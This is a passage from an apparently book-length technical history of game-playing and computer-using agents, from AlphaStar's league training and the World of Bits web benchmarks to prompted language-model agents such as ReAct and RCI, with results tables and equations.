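Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Human games continued to guide the agent. It received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned network, and in some games it received extra reward for following a plan taken from a human game, such as the order of the player's first 20 buildings and units.

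### How strong AlphaStar was without human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data separately. Ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a higher number means a stronger player. A program that does nothing scores 0.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
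| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent. When reinforcement learning started from the imitating network without the penalty, it added only 84 points. Adding the penalty, which kept the agent near human play as it improved, produced the large gain.

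These tests used one map, one race and far less training than the full system, so they do not prove that a longer run from scratch would fail. OpenAI Five got very far in Dota 2 through self-play, without recorded human matches to imitate. But people who knew Dota designed its rewards, scripts and training conditions. By 2019, the strongest reinforcement learning agents for complex games already relied on human knowledge, and AlphaStar learned most of it from recorded human games.

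### The league

An agent trained by self-play can cycle through strategies. It may learn strategy B to beat its original strategy A, then switch to C to beat B, and end up losing to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one test, agents trained by pure self-play won only 46% of games against the past version that was hardest for them to beat.

AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents. The researchers trained twelve agents at the same time and regularly saved frozen copies of them, eventually almost 900. Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every other agent in the league. Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The researchers occasionally reset the exploiters to the network that imitated human players, which brought human strategies back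 into the league.

In about half of its games, a main agent A met saved opponents, choosing opponent B with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^{p}$$

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that A beats half the time comes up five times as often as one that A beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that A always beats never comes up. In the smaller experiments, adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

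The full league ran for 44 days. Each of the twelve agents had 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and played 16,000 games at a time.

### AlphaStar's results

In December 2018, an early version won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It had no camera restriction, looser limits on its speed, and only one race and one map to master. TLO was also playing a race that he doesn't use professionally. In a later match streamed live, MaNa beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

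The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and won 61 of 90 games. Its ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Even its highest rating was slightly below TLO's, which was about 6,335, so AlphaStar was not superhuman.

AlphaStar's anonymity matters when comparing it with OpenAI Five. Opponents did not know whom they were facing and could not study it together, so the test did not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Changes to the game were also a problem. Blizzard, the publisher, replaced some of the official maps a few weeks before the test, and the researchers did not retrain the agent, so it played on only the four of seven maps that it already knew.

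### Mastery of a single game

Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar could take instructions. OpenAI Five could play alongside people, which surprised its developers because it had trained only with copies of itself. But its inputs were units, items, terrain and timers, so a teammate could not tell it to defend the base. AlphaStar came slightly closer because the researchers could give it a list of buildings and units to aim for, but the list covered only the types of plan they had encoded in advance.

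The skill did not transfer to another task either. OpenAI used the same training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but the hand needed its own training in simulation. A network whose inputs and outputs are specific to Dota cannot play StarCraft or operate a web page.

Large-scale training therefore solved one problem at a time, and only where agents could easily get enough practice. OpenAI Five gained about 250 years of experience a day because its developers could run huge numbers of games at once, and OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to gather outside a simulation. Websites are slower and have no built-in score, and Universe, OpenAI's earlier attempt at a general computer-using agent, had already run into both problems.

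## Universe and World of Bits: reinforcement learning on web pages

In 2009, four years before DQN, Branavan, Chen and colleagues at MIT used reinforcement learning to operate desktop software. *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* describes how they trained a program to follow instructions from Microsoft's help website on a copy of Windows 2000. One article explains how to delete a temporary folder. The program had to turn each sentence into commands, such as left-clicking a menu item or typing text into a box.

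Its policy was much simpler than a neural network. For every possible action a in situation s, the program computed 4,438 hand-designed features φ(s, a), such as whether an object was visible or how closely its label resembled a word in the sentence. It multiplied each feature by a weight θ and turned the totals into probabilities:

$$p(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')}}$$

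After each attempt at an article, which earned a reward r, the program adjusted the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r\sum_t \Big(\phi(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{a'} p(a'|s_t)\,\phi(s_t,a')\Big)$$

The bracket compares the features of the chosen action with the average over all the actions available at that moment. If the program clicked objects whose labels matched the sentence, a positive reward raised the weight on matching labels and a negative reward lowered it.

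The researchers could not easily check whether the program had fixed the computer problem, so they used a rougher test. When the program moved on to a new sentence, at least one word in that sentence had to match an object on the screen. If none did, an earlier step had probably gone wrong, and the reward was −1. Otherwise the reward was positive, and higher when the program had used more of the article's words and taken fewer actions.

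The program had about 27 choices at each step, and an article needed about ten actions. It got every action right on 37.5% of 40 new articles, against 10% for a simple rule that left-clicked whatever object a sentence named first. Training on the correct actions for all 70 practice articles raised the figure to 52.5%. Training on reward alone came fairly close to full supervision, but the articles helped a great deal because each sentence described the next few actions. In most later work on web pages, the agent received only the goal.

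### Universe

On December 5, 2016, OpenAI released Universe, software that could turn any program into a reinforcement-learning environment (OpenAI, *Universe*, 2016). The program ran behind a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels of a 1024-by-768 screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements. It needed no access to the program's internals, so the same agent could in principle play a game, edit a spreadsheet or browse the web. People could use the same remote desktop, which made it easy to record demonstrations.

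Universe started with about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games written in Flash. Publishers including EA, Valve and Microsoft Studios gave permission for agents to play larger games later.

OpenAI wrote that researchers usually start agents from scratch and let them "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until some actions happen to bring a reward. Such agents carry nothing over from one task to the next. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on many different programs would build up general knowledge and use it to learn an unfamiliar program quickly. Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, told MIT Technology Review (*New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*, 2016) that he expected the main result to be algorithms that could do this in any field, including robotics.

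Universe was harder to learn in than the Atari emulator because its programs kept running while the agent decided what to do, whereas the emulator waits for the agent's next move. Over the public internet, about 150 milliseconds passed between a change on the screen and the agent's response. OpenAI used Pong to check that agents could still learn. After an hour of training, its starter agent scored +17 out of 21 in a version that ran at four times normal speed, while people playing the same version scored −11.

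Only 100 of Universe's 1,000 Flash games had a reward function at launch. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score from the screen. This method does not work for programs that display no score, such as a mailbox or a booking site.

In early Universe experiments, reinforcement learning worked on several racing games after some standard adjustments. On some browser tasks, the agents could not find the reward by exploring, so OpenAI used behavioural cloning from human demonstrations instead. Universe offered a wide variety of tasks, but the first network trained on them still began with random actions, which almost never earn a reward on a web page.

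Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a different objection in the same MIT Technology Review article. She said that agents learning by trial and error make many mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but not when teaching children fractions, so she thought the tasks in Universe were somewhat cut off from society.

OpenAI later abandoned the platform. A notice on its code page directs users to Retro, a library for older video games that has no browser or desktop environments. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web agents, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the project had been "extremely early". OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent, released that year, the codename World of Bits 2.

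### World of Bits

The original World of Bits was the browser part of Universe. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues divided it into three sets of tasks that differed in how closely they resembled the real web.

MiniWoB consists of 100 small artificial web pages, up from 80 when Universe launched. Each is 160 by 210 pixels, the size of an Atari screen, and comes with an instruction and code that calculates the reward. On the easiest pages, the agent has to click a particular button. Harder ones involve choosing a date, sorting numbers by dragging them, or replying to a message in a simulated mailbox.

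The second set used the booking forms of real airlines, which the agent had to fill in with the details of a given trip. The researchers recorded the traffic between browser and website and replayed it offline so that the untrained agent would not book thousands of real flights.

For the third set of tasks, online workers wrote questions that a person could answer using a website, then demonstrated how to do so with mouse and keyboard. The researchers again stored the web traffic so the tasks would stay the same after the websites changed. Having workers write the questions let the researchers collect many realistic tasks without writing each one themselves.

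Shi and colleagues first trained their network by behavioural cloning on about ten minutes of human demonstrations per MiniWoB task, then continued with reinforcement learning. The network's input was mainly pixels, plus signals marking text on the page that also appeared in the instruction.

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues reported that behavioural cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than random behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the agent scored about 0.97 out of 1 on clicking a named tab, but zero on using a search engine and on typing out a captcha.

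On an Alaska Airlines booking form, the agent earned an average reward of 0.57 out of 1 after about 80 demonstrations. The reward included partial credit for each correct field, so 0.57 is not the share of bookings the agent completed.

### How rarely random clicks succeed

A calculation shows why practice added so little on the longer tasks. Suppose an agent can perform three kinds of mouse action at any point on a 20-by-20 grid laid over the page. That makes 1,200 possible actions. Forwarding Bob's message takes four actions in the right order, counting the entry of Alice's address as one. If exactly one of the 1,200 is right at each step, the chance that a random agent succeeds is

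$$\left(\frac{1}{1200}\right)^4 \approx \frac{1}{2.1\times10^{12}}$$

or about once in two trillion attempts.

This estimate is too pessimistic, because buttons are usually larger than one cell of the grid. If each target covers ten cells, the chance at each step is 1 in 120, and the agent succeeds about once in 200 million attempts. In one of its remote experiments, OpenAI ran 32 environments at five frames a second. At that rate, with one action per frame, the agent would need about two months of continuous clicking to forward the message once, which would give it a single example to learn from.

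Rewards are even harder to reach on real web pages. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Alaska Airlines form with more than 200 elements, compared with 10 to 50 in a typical MiniWoB task. Completing it took at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent had less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of earning any reward, even with partial credit for correct fields.

More computing power could not close a gap of this size. OpenAI Five gained 250 years of experience a day, but it also received rewards for gold, kills and towers throughout the match. Researchers working on web pages instead narrowed the choice of actions, gave credit for partial progress, or collected far more demonstrations.

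### Letting demonstrations narrow the search

Liu and colleagues observed that a demonstration is more useful as a rough plan than as something to copy exactly. A recording of someone forwarding an email shows a particular message in a particular position. Most of that is irrelevant next time, but the four steps, from clicking a message to clicking "Send", stay in the same order. The researchers called this outline a workflow and their method workflow-guided exploration.

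The program first finds every simple description that fits each recorded click. A click on Bob's message could be described as a click on "an element near the text Bob" or on "any element of this type". The first description is too narrow if the next message comes from Carol, and the second covers most of the page. The program starts with no information about which description is best.

For a new task, the agent picks a demonstration with the same kind of goal, chooses one description of the action for each step, and performs a random action that fits it. When an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning makes the descriptions it used more likely to be chosen again. If the descriptions leave five possible actions at each of four steps, a random attempt succeeds about once in 625 tries, compared with about once in 160,000 for an agent choosing among 20 actions at each step.

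The workflows do not depend on what is on the page, so they are unreliable at the task. Their purpose is to produce some successful attempts, which the program stores and uses to train a neural network that does observe the page and the goal. The network is also trained on its own attempts.

The table gives success rates on several of the harder tasks. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the same network trained first by cloning the same ten demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

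| Task | Steps | Cloning, then RL | Workflows alone | Workflows plus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle an email inbox | 4 | 43% | 3% | 99% |
| The same, with the goal as a sentence | 4 | 28% | 0% | 93% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0% | 43% | 84% |
| Act on a given number of matching posts | 12 | 2% | 3% | 42% |
| Act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

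Many of the cloned agents pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration contains that click while the boxes differ each time. Others ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly. More demonstrations helped, but in a further comparison, workflows with ten demonstrations worked better than cloning with a thousand on every task.

In the version of the email task with goals written as sentences, annotators had paraphrased the goal, for example as "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". The network had to handle phrasings that were not in its training data, and it succeeded 93% of the time. This is good evidence that a small network can learn to follow varied wording when the task is limited to one mailbox and a few operations. During exploration, though, the workflows still relied on a structured version of the goal that listed the sender and recipient separately.

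On the Alaska Airlines form, one demonstration was enough for an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.57 in World of Bits. On a harder version that added the number of passengers, the seat type and the choice of a one-way flight, the average reward was 0.86 with ten demonstrations.

The method covered only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, because Liu and colleagues left out those that needed algebra, angle measurement, or any action besides clicking on page elements and typing. The agent also typed only text copied from the goal, so it could enter "Alice" in the address box but could not write her a message.

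### Rewarding each correct field

In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018), Gur, Rueckert and colleagues at Google tried to train a web agent without human demonstrations. Their agent, QWeb, used deep Q-learning, as DQN had on Atari. It split each action into three parts (which element to use, whether to click it or type in it, and which piece of the instruction to type) and added up their values.

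The basic version of QWeb never succeeded on a simplified flight-booking form with three fields, more than 700 airports and over 14 million possible instructions. Each attempt earned +1 for a correct booking and −1 for anything else, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step. An agent that submitted the empty form at once therefore scored about −1.1, while one that tried for ten steps and failed scored −2, so QWeb learned to press "Submit" immediately. Without the step penalty, it either did the same or clicked about at random until time ran out.

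One remedy was to reward partial progress. The researchers knew what the finished form should look like, so they could count how many of its fields were already correct. Writing P(s) for that fraction in situation s, the agent received an extra reward at each step of

$$\gamma\,\big(P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big)$$

On a form with three fields, entering the correct date raises P by a third and immediately earns a reward. Opening the calendar without choosing a date earns nothing. The researchers had split one delayed reward into three earlier ones, much as OpenAI had done for Dota.

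Another remedy was to start with easier versions of the task. In one variant, a program with the right answers filled in some of the form's fields, and QWeb completed the rest. Each field's chance of being prefilled started high, at 85% for example, and gradually fell to zero. In a second variant, QWeb began with goals that involved a single field, and the researchers added more fields as training went on.

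None of these aids worked without a simple comparison of the words in the instruction with the words on the page, because QWeb could not learn the names of hundreds of airports from so few rewards. With this comparison, both kinds of easier start brought success above 90%, and the rewards for partial progress brought it to 100%. QWeb also solved the 12-step task of acting on every matching post, on which workflow-guided exploration had scored zero.

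Gur and colleagues then removed the need for a program that already had the answers. They filled in forms at random and trained a second network to write the instruction that each completed form would satisfy. This is much easier than following an instruction, because the network only has to describe what the form contains. It got 96% of the instructions entirely right, and a QWeb agent trained with them succeeded on up to 99% of the original bookings. Writing instructions this way gives an agent as much practice as it can use, provided that random behaviour produces results worth describing, as it does with forms.

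QWeb needed fewer demonstrations than workflow-guided exploration but more training. On several easy tasks, it took over 3,000 training steps, while workflow-guided exploration took fewer than 1,000. QWeb also depended on knowing the correct final state of the page. Its instructions were lists of labelled values, such as an origin, a destination and a date, so it did not have to interpret sentences.

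### A score at human level, after 6,300 hours of demonstrations

In 2022, DeepMind returned to the original World of Bits combination of behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning. Humphreys and colleagues argued that it had failed for lack of data. The World of Bits team had collected 17 hours of demonstrations. DeepMind hired 77 people, who recorded about 6,300 hours, or more than 2.4 million demonstrations.

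The tasks came from MiniWoB++, an extended benchmark that Liu and colleagues had introduced with their workflow method. It added changing layouts, longer tasks and goals in everyday language, and by this time it contained 104 tasks. The DeepMind agent, CC-Net, had to learn all of them with a single network. It received the pixels, the instruction and the elements of the page, and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard instead of special commands for each element. This let it drag things and click inside drawings, which earlier agents such as QWeb could not do.

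AlphaStar had learned from human games first and practised afterwards, whereas CC-Net did both at the same time. Every update to the network gave equal weight to predicting what a person did in a recording and to earning more reward in the agent's own attempts.

The average score across all the tasks matched that of the human participants. The table shows how uneven the results were from task to task, with 1 as the maximum score. Some of the World of Bits scores are estimates that Humphreys and colleagues read off published charts.

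| Task | People | World of Bits (2017) | CC-Net, cloning only | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward an email | 0.96 | not reported | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Copy and paste | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Click moving items | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

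Behavioral cloning alone failed on most multi-step tasks, even with all 2.4 million demonstrations, and reinforcement learning alone did much worse than the two combined. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the combination did not significantly outperform reinforcement learning alone. Its performance rose with every increase in data, up to the full set.

The human average slightly understates what people can do, because participants worked over a network connection, and the delay probably explains why they almost always missed the moving items. But CC-Net was also at a disadvantage, since it observed the page only about twice a second and so scored zero on a memory game in which buttons flash in sequence. The researchers could not explain why it failed in the terminal, since it typed well in other tasks. They had the resources for only one training run per version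 of the agent, so small differences between versions are unreliable.

CC-Net needed much less practice to learn each task when it trained on all 104 together than when a separate network trained on each, which supports the idea behind Universe. What it learned about clicking, typing and dragging in one task helped with others. Humphreys and colleagues measured this benefit only on tasks in the training set.

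### Why ordinary websites remained out of reach

By 2022, these methods could forward an email in a simulated mailbox as reliably as a person, but none had produced an agent that could carry out a user's requests on ordinary websites. The rewards, the websites and the language were all obstacles.

Every MiniWoB++ task has its own code for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Branavan and colleagues had found it difficult to check even whether Windows had carried out an instruction, and Universe had rewards for only a tenth of its Flash games. QWeb needed the complete correct answer in advance to give its extra rewards, as well as a final check. Someone with that answer for an airline's website could write a short script to fill in the form. Training on a wide range of real tasks would have required thousands of success checks. Humphreys and colleagues also acknowledged that MiniWoB++ left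 out the difficulty of working out what a person wants.

A live website is also a bad place for millions of failed attempts, since mistakes have real consequences and the site may change before training ends. Recorded traffic avoids these problems, but a recording contains only the pages that somebody visited. Liu and colleagues went beyond recording with the Alaska Airlines form. They moved the page into the MiniWoB software, replaced the airline's server with a small program of their own and fixed the date at March 1, 2017. Their agent therefore learned to use the airline's real form, but on a site that behaved differently from the live one.

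CC-Net also relied on inputs that aren't available everywhere. When the researchers removed the list of page elements and left only the pixels, performance fell by 75%. In MiniWoB++, that list includes even the shapes in drawings, but real pages often don't list them, and some desktop programs expose no list at all. The agent could also paste in text that the benchmark supplied for each task. Without that text, it still did surprisingly well by highlighting words in the instruction and dragging them into the right box, but it couldn't compose its own sentences.

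Language was probably the deepest problem. CC-Net recognised 370 words. A formula that ignores meaning assigned every other word to one of 1,000 numbered slots, so unrelated words could share a slot. This is enough for a benchmark whose instructions come from templates. On an ordinary website, such an agent would have to learn separately that "basket", "cart" and "bag" all lead to the checkout, and do the same for thousands of other words. The 6,300 hours of demonstrations covered 104 miniature tasks, and nothing suggests that they would have taught the agent the meaning of terms such as "refund policy".

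Humphreys and colleagues saw large language models, which had already learned such things from text, as a promising way to connect people's requests with a computer's actions. The following year, *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) described two lines of work on MiniWoB++. One still relied on large amounts of human annotation, as CC-Net had. The other simply prompted companies' general-purpose language models to do the tasks.

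## ReAct and RCI: language models prompted to do text and web tasks

In 2020, researchers used a language model to suggest moves to a reinforcement-learning agent playing text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. By 2023, a larger model could do some text and web tasks without further training when given an instruction and one or two worked examples.

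### CALM and WebGPT

Text adventures use text instead of pixels and a joystick, but the number of possible commands is enormous. Zork recognises 697 words, which allow more than 200 billion four-word combinations, nearly all of them nonsense. In one room the useful command is "move rug", because the rug covers a trap door.

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to narrow the choice of commands in text games. They further trained GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web text, on transcripts of people playing 590 text games. Their system, CALM, used this model to generate 30 plausible commands for each situation. A second network used Q-learning to learn from the game's score which of the 30 to choose.

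On 28 games that were not in the transcripts, CALM earned 9.4% of the maximum score on average, compared with 5.6% for a program that followed hand-written rules. When GPT-2 started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the average fell to 6.8%. Choosing at random among the 30 commands lowered it to 1.8%. Without the transcripts, the pretrained GPT-2 produced commands the games could not process. CALM therefore needed general pretraining, game transcripts, and a million steps of reinforcement learning on every new game.

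A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a browser to GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion weights. At each step, GPT-3 received a question, the text of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a numbered link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. Finally, it wrote an answer citing the passages it had quoted.

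The researchers thought that a model with only general pretraining could not use this browser because it would not know the command format, so they trained GPT-3 further, or fine-tuned it, on about 6,000 demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers to the same question, and used most of them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model added little to this selection.

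Developers can teach a language model the command format without fine-tuning. They describe the commands in the prompt and add one or two finished examples, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

### ReAct: reasoning as an action

Shunyu Yao, first author of the CALM paper, also led the work on ReAct, whose name combines "reason" and "act". Other researchers had already found that language models answer questions better when they write out their reasoning first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model prompted this way cannot check its reasoning against anything outside itself. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action.

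They did this by enlarging the set of actions. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts, and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the ReAct agent chooses from

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no new observation. The harness only adds it to the context c, the record of everything the agent has observed, done and written so far:

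$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

This is useful because the model's next action depends on everything in its context. Suppose the agent is looking for a spray bottle to put on a toilet. After it has searched several cupboards, the record is long, and the facts it needs to choose the right next action are scattered through it. A thought such as "I have found the spray bottle, and next I need to take it" puts those facts in one place. Thoughts can also split a goal into steps, suggest where to look, or change a failed plan.

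A network trained from scratch would have little chance of discovering this technique, since almost every random string of text is useless as a thought. Yao and his co-authors observed that learning to choose among so many possible strings requires strong prior knowledge of language. They used Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that already had this knowledge, and did not train it further for the main experiments.

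### Two examples in the prompt against 100,000 demonstrations

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent receives one of six types of task, such as examining some paper under a desk lamp, and types commands to move around and handle objects. A house can have more than 50 locations, and a task can take more than 50 steps, so it helps to know that lamps are usually on desks or dressers.

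The researchers wrote out three solved games for each type of task and put two of them in the prompt. They compared ReAct with the same model prompted without thoughts, and with BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation learning.

| Agent | What it learned each type of task from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BUTLER | About 100,000 expert demonstrations | 37% |
| PaLM, actions only | 2 examples in the prompt | 45% |
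| PaLM with ReAct | 2 examples in the prompt | 71% |

Each figure is the best of several attempts. Across six prompts with different pairs of examples, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt scored 48%, still above BUTLER's best result. But a GPT-2 model that Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret fine-tuned on 3,553 tasks in 2021 had done much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues left that agent out of the comparison because it had trained on all six task types together.

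### WebShop

The other test, *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), was closer to ordinary computer use. It uses a shopping website with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Online workers wrote 12,087 instructions, such as a request for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for under $90. The agent can type a search or choose a button on the page, and the episode ends when it buys something.

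The site calculates the reward by comparing the purchase with the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type is low when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys the right shoe without selecting the colour therefore gets a reward of 3/4, which is not a success because only a reward of 1 counts as one.

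| Agent | What it learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the whole instruction and buy the first result | Nothing | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 1,012 human demonstrations | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | The same demonstrations, plus practice on 10,587 instructions | 28.7% |
| PaLM, actions only | 1 example in the prompt | 30.1% |
| PaLM with ReAct | 1 example in the prompt | 40.0% |
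| Expert shoppers | | 59.6% |

With a single example, PaLM matched the trained agents even without writing thoughts, and writing thoughts raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. The trained agents were also built on pretrained language models, the smaller BERT and BART. When the WebShop team instead gave the button-choosing network random initial weights, the imitation agent's success rate fell by nearly two thirds.

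Reinforcement learning raised the average reward slightly but not the success rate. The agent's average episode shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and it selected the right options less often. The partial credit in the reward formula may explain this, since a quick purchase with the wrong colour still earns most of the reward. Expert shoppers visited 11.3 pages on average and often returned to an earlier product.

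### How much the thoughts contribute

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that alternating thoughts with actions explained ReAct's success. They repeated the ALFWorld test with newer models and changed the examples in the prompt. In one version they moved all of an example's thoughts before the first action. In another they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase with no information about the task.

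| Model | Original ReAct examples | All thoughts at the start | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% |

Three of the four models did better when the thoughts came first, so the alternation seems to matter little. Verma and his co-authors concluded that the content of the thoughts also matters little, but their results for Claude Opus suggest otherwise, since its success rate fell by almost half when the stock phrase replaced the thoughts. They did not test examples without thoughts. In the original experiment, removing the thoughts had lowered PaLM's success rate by 26 percentage points.

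Their other objection is stronger. The models did much worse when the examples came from a different type of task, even one as similar as moving one object instead of two. ReAct's prompts had always matched the type of task being tested. Someone therefore has to write examples for each type, which is far less work than recording 100,000 demonstrations but is still specific to the task.

Written thoughts also let a person correct the agent. In one failed ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task without retraining. The same cycle of thought, action and observation still appears in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing.

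### RCI: criticising a plan before acting on it

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, applied prompting to MiniWoB++, the set of small web tasks on which CC-Net had reached human level. Their method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), has the model write a plan, look for problems in it, and write a better one. The model then revises each action in up to three stages:

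- It proposes the next action according to the plan.
- It rewrites the action to fit the current page. "Click the email from Bob" becomes a click on a particular element in the page's code.
- If the action doesn't match one of the permitted command formats, the harness asks for a corrected version, up to three times.

The following invented run illustrates this procedure with simplified commands. The instruction is "Forward Bob's message to Alice", and the page is a small inbox.

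| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| First plan | Open Bob's message, type "Alice" in the address box, click "Send". |
| Criticism | The plan never clicks "Forward", so there will be no address box to type in. |
| Revised plan | Open Bob's message, click "Forward", click the address box, type "Alice", click "Send". |
| Action 1 | Click element 7 (the message whose sender is Bob). |
| Action 2, first version | Press the Forward button. (The harness rejects this format.) |
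| Action 2, corrected | Click element 12 (the button labelled "Forward"). |
| Action 3 | Click element 15 (the box labelled "to"). |
| Action 4 | Type "Alice". |
| Action 5 | Click element 18 (the button labelled "Send"). |

The model gets the element numbers from the page, the command formats from the prompt, and most of the rest from pretraining. The inbox doesn't show that "Bob's message" means a message Bob sent, or that "to Alice" names the next recipient. Pretraining also lets the model predict that "Forward" opens a form with an empty address box, so it can find the mistake in the first plan without making it on the page. It can also put the steps in a plausible order, since people have written many descriptions of sending email.

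Earlier agents had to get this knowledge from the task itself. Workflow-guided exploration inferred the order of steps from ten demonstrations, and CC-Net trained on an average of about 23,000 demonstrations per task. If a pretrained model makes the right choice 95% of the time at each of the four steps, it succeeds in about 81% of its attempts, so reinforcement learning has much less to add on a task this short.

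### RCI's results on MiniWoB++

Kim and his co-authors tested RCI on 55 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. The prompts contained fewer than two demonstrations per task on average. The agent received no reward, though the researchers still used the benchmark's checks to determine whether each attempt had succeeded.

RCI's average success rate was about 41 percentage points higher than that of WebN-T5-3B, a smaller language model that Google researchers had fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations. RCI scored slightly below CC-Net, but CC-Net could paste in text that the benchmark supplied, while RCI had to write its own. Without that text, CC-Net scored about six points lower than RCI.

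| Task | WebN-T5-3B | CC-Net | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward an email | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with instructions that people had paraphrased | 33% | 100% | 94% |
| Tick the named boxes in a large set | 22% | 71% | 94% |
| Delete a file in a terminal | not tested | 0% | 100% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 48% | 83% | 56% |
| Choose a word from an autocomplete list | 22% | 100% | 58% |
| Guess a number from 0 to 9 | 0% | 100% | 20% |

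The terminal task, which CC-Net had never solved, requires the agent to list the files, find the one with the right ending and type a command to delete it. These steps are hard to learn from clicks but familiar to a model pretrained on large amounts of text about computers.

Kim and colleagues identified three main types of failure. The first came from tasks that required a long sequence of steps. To guess a number, RCI planned to try every digit in turn, which could take more than 50 steps, and it sometimes lost its place and never recovered. The second came from tasks that required several steps of reasoning about one action. In tic-tac-toe, the agent failed to block an opponent who was about to win, and in the autocomplete task it could not work out how many times to press the down arrow. The third came from tasks that depend on the appearance of the page. RCI received only the page's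 code, so it could not count shapes in a drawing.

The choice of tasks favoured RCI in some respects. The researchers left out flight booking and calendar tasks because the code for those pages was too long for the models. They also limited several simulated inboxes to three to six emails, and added the terminal task, among others, because CC-Net had done badly on it.

It's also unclear how much of RCI's success came from criticism. RCI raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78% to 85%, but that experiment used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without this outside signal, accuracy fell to 73% because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones. On web pages, checking whether a command matches a permitted format does provide an outside signal. Removing this check lowered success on the easier tasks by 60%.

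RCI needed no training on web tasks, but it relied on more than general pretraining. The original GPT-3, which had no other training, did poorly with RCI, while later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions did much better.

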